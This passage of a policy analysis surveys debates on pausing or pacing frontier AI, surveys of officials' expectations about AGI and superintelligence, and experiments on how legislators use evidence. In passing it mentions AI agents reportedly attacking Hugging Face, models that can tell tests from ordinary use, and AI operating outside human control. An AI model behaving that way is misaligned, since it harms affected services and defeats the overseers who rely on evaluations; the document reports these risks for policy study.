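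Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly met this objection. It outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Anyone who gave up that belief would have much less reason to prefer a slowdown to a ban.

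China raised a different objection. Amodei's September essay had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to hold it back, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. This is a difficulty for the third step of the plan, because a government has little reason to join a slowdown if it expects its rival to use it to pull further ahead.

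### Staying ahead of rivals

Amodei had explained why he wants both in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. If the United States were two years ahead of China, he said, it could spend six months of that lead making its AI safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, each would have to worry that the other's AI was unsafe and that the other would use it to dominate. He thinks export controls help because they lengthen the lead without anyone having to speed up.

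This is probably the best argument for staying ahead, since it appeals even to people who are very worried about loss of control. A politician who talks only about beating China may have it in mind. But a lead makes AI safer only if the country in front is willing to give up some of it, and a leader who fears that any lead could vanish will be reluctant to do so. If the lead is only a few months, there is also little to give up.

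Others care more about who will hold power. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern AI. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) praised the Trump administration for recognising that America must win the AI race with China.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence. A state that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI could sabotage the rival's project, at first with cyberattacks and in the extreme by bombing data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would make an all-out bid for dominance. The plan requires states to see what their rivals are doing, which is difficult because training runs are easy to hide. A state might also attack because it had misread an ordinary project.

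RAND, an American research organisation, assumes that nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will unfold. It recommends that the United States invest now to keep its options open, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. Its strategy aims for both an American advantage and humanity's survival, and includes investment in AI safety, technology for verifying any future agreements, and emergency plans.

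The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* questions the belief, common among American policymakers, that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins and everyone else loses. If that belief is wrong, the United States may be damaging relations with China for a prize that doesn't exist. A supporter of RAND's approach could reply that a country can want good options without holding that belief, much as people buy insurance without expecting a fire. That reply is a better argument for research and improved intelligence gathering than for cutting corners on safety.

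People who want America to lead also disagree about how. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes one camp that would keep the best technology at home and another that would sell it everywhere, so that it becomes the world's standard and rivals have less reason to develop their own. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is in the second camp. In 2025 he called the controls on chip exports a failure and said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Huang thinks the safe way to develop AI is in the open. Nvidia would profit from selling more chips, but economists and security specialists with no such financial interest also disagree about whether export controls work.

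### Governing a transformative technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both changed the world. They reject the idea that AI is like a new species that people must either stop or master.

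Their position has developed since. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. They also want to address such obstacles, and ask which parts of drug testing could safely be made faster.

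Kapoor and colleagues also observe that many AI executives and many of the industry's fiercest critics assume superintelligence would overcome every such obstacle. Anyone who assumes this will see the pace of AI progress as the main thing to control. Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they don't want to depend on every developer aligning its models properly.

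However, slow organisations don't delay every danger. A hospital needs approval to use a new drug, but a swarm of AI agents could attack the internet without it. AI research may also speed up inside a company that faces few outside obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote.

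Newer models have appeared since those tests, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat regularly. If agents start producing research that experts accept, the case for relying on slow adoption will weaken. Resilience would still help against cyberattacks and other harms that people can recover from, but much less against the kind of disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

### The charge that superintelligence talk misleads leaders

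Asking whether leaders understand superintelligence may already assume too much. Some critics think the real problem with leaders' understanding is that they have listened too much to talk of superintelligence.

O'Shaughnessy (2023) wrote *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace when Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden had just begun to raise the subject. He argued that leaders didn't appreciate how many doubtful assumptions lay behind the idea of superintelligence. More data and computing power might stop producing better models, good data might run out, and the rising costs might be hard to sustain. Existing methods might never overcome basic flaws, such as making up facts and failing in unfamiliar situations. He also noted that huge investments in self-driving cars had not yet paid off, and that the discoveries credited to AI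 depended on scientists' ingenuity.

AI progress has overtaken much of this. Kapoor and colleagues, who are not enthusiasts for superintelligence, now describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. Models work alone for hours on programming tasks and write most of Anthropic's new code. The limits O'Shaughnessy described in 2023 have not stopped progress, and a leader who dismissed superintelligence on those grounds today would be badly out of date. This progress does not prove that superintelligence will arrive, but it is no longer reasonable to treat the possibility as science fiction.

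O'Shaughnessy's three questions for leaders have held up much better because they don't depend on a forecast. He asked whether superintelligence was drawing attention away from existing problems, whether it was being used to justify costly policies, and whether it was shutting people out of the debate. In 2023 the White House's voluntary agreement with AI companies covered only models more powerful than any that then existed. Altman won praise in Congress while avoiding questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also warned that if governments treated AI as a security matter, they would make more decisions about it in meetings that civil rights groups and poorer countries could not attend.

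Some people still suspect that companies benefit from talk of superintelligence. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology "prophets" for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Berkowitz reported that when Amodei called for a slowdown, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

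AI companies probably benefit from some of the talk about superintelligence, and leaders should check who would gain from each proposed rule. But self-interest doesn't explain why Miotti wants to prohibit the superintelligence these companies are trying to build, or why the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Some policies also help with both present harms and future risks. For example, outside testing with legal force could catch a model that leaks private data as well as one that evades control. Money and parliamentary time are limited, though, so a minister who sets up a superintelligence unit should be able to say what the government will do less of.

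### Whether knowing more makes experts worry more

If disagreement about AI came mostly from ignorance, the experts who knew most about the risks should be the most worried. Field (2025) looked for this pattern in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", which is stricter than the usual definition.

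Many respondents knew little about the ideas behind the warnings:

| Concept | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI as it becomes more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things, such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
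| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

Respondents who knew more about these ideas tended to be more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group had only about 25 people, so 15% is about four of them. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts statistically for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

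A correlation also can't show what causes what. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry, or worried people may read more about it. Working in AI safety could also produce both the knowledge and the worry. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field did the study. But they knew the terms far better than the other participants and were much more worried, so they could account for a good part of the correlation.

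Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a sceptic could say that worry comes from not knowing enough engineering. The data support neither conclusion strongly.

The survey also included a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, including a summary of fears about alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and, for comparison, a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the passages had any effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey. Still, the result does not support the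 hope that one good briefing would bring informed people into agreement.

People who agree that catastrophic risks warrant concern can still disagree about how serious those risks are. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, so a minister who says "we take this risk seriously" has told us very little about how serious they think it is.

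### What a leader should know whichever side is right

The four camps agree more than they appear to. Amodei, RAND, Kapoor and colleagues, and those who want a ban all treat AI as potentially transformative. Amodei would limit recursive self-improvement by law, while Kapoor and colleagues want to measure progress towards it as an early warning, so both think governments need to watch it. Most of the camps also want outsiders to find out what is happening inside the companies.

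Leaders need the same basic knowledge whichever policy they prefer. They need to know how developers train and test AI, how fast it is improving, how rivals may react and how uncertain all of this is. They also need to know that governments can't rely on companies alone to report the danger.

A leader with this knowledge could still reasonably choose any of the four policies, but should be able to answer the main objection to the one they choose. A supporter of a ban should be able to explain how to get other countries to obey it, and a supporter of a slowdown should know who would punish companies that broke the rules. Someone who wants to stay ahead should be able to say how much of the lead they would give up for safety. Someone who trusts institutions to adapt should know which test result would convince them that AI was moving too fast for institutions to keep up.

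## Surveys of officials and legislators

Researchers have surveyed three groups of American policymakers about AI: state legislators in 2021 and 2022, local elected officials in 2022 and 2023, and national security practitioners in 2026. The 2026 survey is the most relevant because it included questions about when respondents expected superintelligence and how much risk they would accept. All three surveys recorded beliefs but did not test knowledge, and none covered heads of government.

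### Who answered the 2026 survey

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran the 2026 survey. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers that 111 people gave to more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July.

About 87% of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47% had served in the defence department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 17% in Congress. The group included former under secretaries and retired generals. The 87% combines current and former officials, so it doesn't show how many respondents can still affect a decision.

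IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and offered each person $150. As a result, 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. An official who had never thought much about AI was unlikely to take part, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably has too many people who consider AI important. In the foreword, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, write that they chose the sample size to avoid bias in either direction, but a larger sample from the same networks would have had the same bias.

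The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, funded the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, advised on the questions, and two of the four authors work there. IST says its funders do not determine its conclusions. But the project set out from the start to measure expected dates and the probability of losing control, so it was bound to draw attention to subjects its funder cares about.

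### When respondents expect superintelligence

The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems as AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. The "ASI-like" definition is slightly stricter than the usual one for superintelligence, because it covers all domains rather than almost all.

For each milestone, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it. The 50% year was their best guess. For AGI, the median best guess was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, reports that the median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040.

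The median predicted date for superintelligence was 2038. If these dates are right, the US president elected in 2028 would be in office when AGI arrives, and the one elected in 2036 when superintelligence does. But 20 respondents said the step from AGI to superintelligence would never happen. If the median excludes them, the median for all respondents would be later than 2038.

Some respondents thought these were the wrong questions. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and another accused companies of manipulating the definitions to attract investment. Of the group, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI and 39% were sceptical.

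### Losing control and accepting risk

The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and many respondents answered near one extreme or the other.

Some of this spread may come from the wording. Definitions of loss of control vary widely, and a respondent thinking of a brief escape would give a higher number than one imagining the end of human government. Answers to another question suggest that many respondents had something milder in mind. Most put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 below 5%. Someone who gives loss of control a 33% chance and such a catastrophe a 5% chance must believe that at most about 15% of losses of control would lead to one.

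IST has described the 33% figure in three ways. In the full report, it is a median probability. The press release said that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, and added the phrase "with no way to regain it". *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that at the launch event the IST report's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Someone who gives an event a 33% chance thinks it is twice as likely not to happen as to happen. An official who saw only the press release or the launch summary would be misled about what other officials believe.

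Forty-two people answered the survey's optional section on cybersecurity. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace, and 28% were somewhat confident. Almost half said it would depend entirely on how people had set the system up. The survey closed just before the public learnt that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Tkeshelashvili is sure that this and similar incidents would have influenced the answers.

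According to the Institute for Security and Technology, 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 5% or more, and 26% put it at 10% or more. Most thought the chance of human extinction within 50 years was below 1%.

IST then asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The answers varied enormously:

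| Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| From 1% to below 5% | About 15% |
| From 5% to below 20% | 14% |
| 20% or more | 12% |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

IST compared each person's estimate of the risk with their own limit and found that 61% put the risk at or above the limit. That percentage covers only the 56 of 111 respondents who gave concrete answers to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher band than their limit, 9 put both in the same band, and 22 put the risk in a lower band. The 61% combines the first two groups, but the bands are too wide to show whether the risk exceeded the limit for the nine people in the second. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore overstate this result when they write that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their personal threshold, because only 45% of the 56 put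 the risk in a higher band than their limit.

Even so, around 25 people with extensive experience of government think their country is accepting more risk than it should. When asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38% of the full sample wanted a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed.

These answers can be consistent. A person may think the danger is too high but that slowing down alone would barely reduce it, because rivals would carry on. This explanation fits the finding that 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons. Yet respondents also rated international coordination as the least effective of the listed ways to reduce catastrophic risk, so many of them seem to want agreements without expecting much from them.

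Only 10% wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous. This is the closest of the four options to superintelligence, and it is what the leading companies are building.

### What specialists say about senior officials

IST also asked respondents to describe the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. They most often wrote about speed. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others described colleagues who were only starting conversations that specialists had been having for years, and officials who assumed they had time to plan.

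Expertise was another common theme. Respondents complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and said that policymakers were "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Some argued that officials who can't assess AI themselves have to rely on the companies that sell it, which can then steer policy towards their own profits. Several respondents wanted the government to be able to test models independently.

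The comments support both the view that officials underrate AI and the view that they believe too much of the hype. One respondent said leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to build language models into military equipment. Another thought that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and that this had held back innovation. An official could easily make several of these mistakes at once, for example by trusting a chatbot with intelligence analysis today while assuming that AI in 2030 will be much the same.

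The comments are still weak evidence of how large the gap is. The question assumed a gap existed and asked people to name the biggest one, so the answers could not show how many respondents thought their superiors understood AI well enough. Specialists in many fields believe their bosses neglect their subject. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also used language models to help find themes in the comments, though researchers then read all the answers. The paper seldom reports how many people raised each point.

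Reiner and Shanahan instead argue from the survey that the national security community has already reached the right conclusion about AI, but its institutions have failed to act on it. If they are right, more briefings would do little good, and governments would need better procedures and someone with the authority to use them. Their argument is consistent with respondents' views on defending against AI threats, where 59% named the speed of response as one of the most significant gaps and 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks.

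But most of the people who reached this conclusion were AI specialists, not the presidents, cabinet secretaries and members of Congress who could act on it. Institutions might be failing to act because their leaders understand the danger but have other priorities, or because those leaders have never heard the specialists' view. The survey can't show which explanation is right, since it didn't include the leaders.

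### Local and state politicians

Two older surveys reached elected politicians, who were less likely to specialise in AI. Both are now mainly of historical interest because they began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and AI has changed a great deal since.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. When asked whether they felt adequately informed to make decisions about AI, 52% said no and 30% said yes. But 57% thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Learning little about AI was probably a reasonable choice for a local councillor who expected to spend those years on roads and schools.

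Opinions changed quickly between the two waves:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials who thought government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who thought so | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who thought so | 43% | 68% |
| Officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Officials who expected it to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The gap between the parties on regulation fell from 32 percentage points to 16. Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT probably contributed to the rise in support, although they can't rule out other causes. They expect further jumps as AI advances.

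The change shows that politicians' views on AI can shift a lot in a year, but not that they understood it better. An official might have tried ChatGPT, read about its limits and concluded that AI needed rules, or might just have seen more worrying headlines. Most of the risks that officials expected were also familiar ones, such as more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%). The 24% who said they didn't know whether AI would affect the probability of a war between great powers may have given the most sensible answer.

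Members of both parties had similar expectations about AI's effects but disagreed about policy. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of a wide range of measures, including rules to make AI safe, robust and fair.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how such disagreements start in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. In December 2021, following up an earlier experiment, they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. Staff or legislators from 129 legislative offices in 44 states completed it, a response rate of about 2%. The respondents were slightly more Republican than state legislators as a whole but otherwise resembled them in the characteristics the researchers checked. They may still have been unusually interested in AI. The researchers counted offices rather than individuals, so staff may have written some of the answers.

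The survey found broad support for AI policy in both parties, even for types of regulation that might be expected to divide them. Jacobson and colleagues combined it with four case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, and concluded that the parties could cooperate because neither had yet taken a position on AI. Legislators deferred to experts whom both sides trusted. Supporters of a bill could also place it in a policy area where the parties argued less, for example insurance rather than policing, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping".

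Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed and as lobbyists became better organised. Legislators who had agreed on studying AI or on mild rules disagreed about stronger ones. The case studies may overstate early cooperation, because the researchers chose only bills that became law, and bills with support from both parties are more likely to pass.

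Hatz and colleagues found a shrinking gap between the parties in support for AI regulation in general, while Jacobson and colleagues describe growing disputes between them over particular measures. These findings can both be true, since people who agree that government should regulate AI can still disagree about a specific penalty.

This matters for superintelligence because no party had an established position on it at the time of these surveys. Legislators without party guidance have to listen to experts or work out a view alone. Once the parties take sides, legislators can follow their party, so even a confident and consistent position is poor evidence of understanding. Superintelligence could become a question of defence, jobs or business regulation, and each would bring different party loyalties into the debate.

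All three surveys are American, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that their results probably don't represent views in other countries.

### Comparing expected dates

IST's respondents expect AGI much sooner than some other experts do. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, so the two surveys briefly overlapped.

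The panel's definition of AGI was much more demanding than IST's. It required a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and more than half of the panel would have to agree that it existed.

The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it does happen by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Those dates are earlier than they would be without the assumption. Experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 was about 40%, half of the 80%, and by the same rough calculation their chance of AGI by 2039 was about 20%. IST's median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040.

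The definitions must explain part of this difference. IST let respondents decide what "human-level" meant, and an AI could match an average person in every domain many years before it could beat the best professionals at a reasonable price. But the two groups also seem to disagree about how soon AI will advance. IST's respondents gave a median date of 2038 for AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. Such a system would presumably meet most of the panel's test for AGI, and 2038 is 12 years before the experts' date.

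Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, which is a less demanding standard. The panel run by their own partner gave much later dates, so whether officials agree with forecasters depends on which forecasters they are compared with.

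The later dates are not necessarily more accurate. The panel also predicted the length of the software tasks AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before it closed, METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. (METR's estimate of 16 hours or more for the same model used a 50% success rate.) In three weeks, AI had made most of the progress that the median expert expected to take more than eight months. This one result doesn't establish when AGI will arrive, but it is a reason to doubt that the experts' dates are too early.

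*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults and dates the surveys to August 2026.

| Group | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
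| National security practitioners (IST) | Human-level AI in all domains | Median best guess of 2032 |
| National security practitioners (IST) | AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains | Median best guess of 2038 |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI that outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs, within a cost limit | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
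| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Anthropic staff | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
| US adults | The same | 39% expect it |

The 91% of Anthropic staff who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 are not all predicting AGI by then, because an AI might make a great discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run a school or argue a case in court. Nobody can therefore convert their answers into a date to compare with IST's 2032.

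The Korean summary reports that staff and the public had similar views of what AI can do today, so they differed mainly about the future. Their experiences of using AI also differed widely. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff said AI cut the time a suitable task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work. More than half of staff thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least four-fifths of the work they do today, while 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

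Anthropic's staff may be more accurate because they see what the newest models can do. They may also be too optimistic about the pace of progress, since people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to join an AI company, and many employees gain financially if it does. Ministers should keep both possibilities in mind when they hear that "insiders" expect enormous change by 2030. If they are told that "experts" expect AGI in 2050, they should ask what those experts mean by AGI and whether they assumed that it would eventually arrive.

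### Beliefs without a test of knowledge

A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2032 doesn't show whether the respondent has studied the evidence for years or is repeating a date from a podcast. IST asked people how familiar they were with advanced AI concepts but didn't ask them to explain any. The local officials rated how well informed they felt, which may reflect confidence as much as knowledge. An official who has just learned how complicated AI is might feel less informed than a colleague who has read one article.

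One part of the IST survey worked a little like a test. A person's year for a 10% chance of AGI should never be later than their year for a 50% chance, because the chance can't reach 50% before it reaches 10%. Seventeen of the 111 respondents gave years in an impossible order, and two more gave all three in reverse. Some probably misread the form, but about one in six of these experienced people gave forecasts that could not be right as written, on a subject where leaders need to handle uncertainty well. The researchers kept the middle year from the 17 muddled answers and discarded the other two.

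Officials' beliefs alone reveal little about their understanding, as views on safety testing show. About three-quarters of IST's respondents rated model testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risk, more than for any other measure. A respondent might give that answer without knowing that recent models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, or might know this and still prefer testing because the alternatives seem worse. A researcher could separate these cases by showing officials a clean test result, asking what it proves, and asking again after telling them that the model had recognised the test.

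None of these surveys included a head of government. The closest were about 30 IST respondents who had worked in the Executive Office of the President, some of whom may have briefed a president on AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't report this group's answers separately, and even if they did, the answers would only show what a president could have heard from advisers.

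## Experiments and simulation exercises with policymakers

Experiments can add to surveys of officials' stated beliefs by showing what officials do with new information. Researchers choose at random who receives the information, then compare the results. In a simulation exercise, officials or experts play a government in a crisis while researchers take notes. Most experiments on politicians concern ordinary subjects such as schools and taxes, so applying their results to superintelligence requires some care.

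### What gets a legislator's attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what makes American state legislators engage with AI policy. In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who direct a research lab on AI governance at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices. (The survey of 129 offices by Jacobson and colleagues followed up this experiment.)

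Each office received one of six emails at random. Some offered expert information, with fact sheets. Others told a story, for example about growing competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The control emails gave only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also stressed either the economic and geopolitical side of AI or its social and ethical side. All invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

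Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the material, registered for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. (They later gave the figure for stories as 30% in an article for a London School of Economics blog.) They concluded that stories worked as well as expertise, which surprised them because AI is a technical subject.

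These are relative increases. As a hypothetical example, if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws engaged more. So did offices in well-resourced legislatures, although the legislatures with the fewest staff probably need the most help.

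Engagement doesn't show that a legislator understands AI. A click shows that someone in the office, perhaps an aide, was curious enough to open a link. A legislator could watch the whole webinar and still believe that programmers write an AI system's behaviour line by line. To measure comprehension, the researchers would have had to question legislators afterwards and compare the answers of those who got stories with those of legislators who got facts. The two groups might have differed a good deal. For instance, a legislator might learn about AI's power from a story about competition with China, but not about the problem of controlling it.

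Other experiments on attention have the same limit. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, describes similar work at Penn State on how researchers can reach policymakers about subjects such as substance use. *Which information do politicians pay attention to* covers more than 6,000 candidates in Denmark's 2021 municipal elections. The researchers expected candidates to care most about which problems rival parties were taking up. But according to a summary by PoliSciData, 26.9% of candidates opened a report when the message promoting it cited statistics and 26.5% when it cited public opinion, higher rates than when it cited rival parties or news coverage. Six weeks before the election, these politicians apparently wanted facts, or were at least interested enough to look at them.

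### Whether evidence changes their minds

What politicians do with evidence once they have it is a harder question, and the research seems to conflict.

In their 2019 paper *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues ran survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The politicians saw figures on user satisfaction with two providers of a public service and judged which provider was doing better. When they knew that one provider was public and the other private, their existing views on privatisation affected how they read the figures. This is motivated reasoning, or interpreting evidence to support what one already believes or wants. The politicians' prior views mattered more as they received more evidence, although the researchers had expected more evidence to overcome this bias.

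In their 2018 paper *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Lior Sheffer and colleagues compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens on decision tasks. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors as the citizens. They were more likely to keep backing a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and to prefer whichever option the researchers presented as the status quo. Their willingness to take risks also depended heavily on whether the researchers presented the same outcomes as gains or losses.

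In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied the narrower question of how far policymakers, development practitioners and researchers changed their estimates when shown the results of studies. Participants updated more on good news than on bad news, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was.

The most encouraging results come from experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort et al., 2021). In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn what evaluation studies had found, and they changed their beliefs when they learnt it. In another, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which raised the chance that a municipality would send such letters by 10 percentage points. Information alone therefore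 changed what some governments did, but most municipalities whose mayors heard about the research did not change their policy because of it.

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment inside an American state legislature. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he met about 75 legislators on behalf of a caucus, with briefings prepared on 16 real bills. He briefed each legislator on four bills chosen at random, so he could compare that legislator's positions on those four with their positions on the other twelve. This kept a generally open-minded legislator from distorting the result. The Niskanen Center introduced his work as an optimistic account of lawmakers.

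Much of the conflict between the Danish and Brazilian results is probably due to differences between the tasks. Danish parties have argued for decades about private companies running public services, so a councillor who reads the figures honestly may have to admit that the other side has a point. Hardly anyone has strong feelings about reminder letters, which cost little and may help a mayor collect more tax. A smaller conflict is harder to explain. Hjort and colleagues found that officials valued studies with larger samples more, whereas Vivalt and Coville found that people neglected uncertainty. Perhaps officials notice a study's size more easily than the range around its result.

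Superintelligence partly resembles both the letters and the privatisation dispute. Many legislators had no party line on it to defend when researchers surveyed them. But slowing AI down could be very expensive, and no president can look up how a similar policy worked in 2,000 other places. Leaders who have already promised to win an AI race, or spent billions on it, are in a situation much like the one in which Sheffer and colleagues found that politicians made their worst decisions. No experiment has tested this with AI, but if these findings carry over, a briefing will do the most good before a leader has taken a side, and a longer briefing afterwards may only harden the leader's view.

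The evidence from the Brazilian mayors deserves some extra weight here because they run governments, though small ones, and can adopt a policy themselves instead of casting one vote among many.

### Intelligence Rising

In simulation exercises, players make decisions about advanced AI while other people react to them. The best-documented one is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) draws lessons from 30 sessions of an early version. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 later games, which took almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024.

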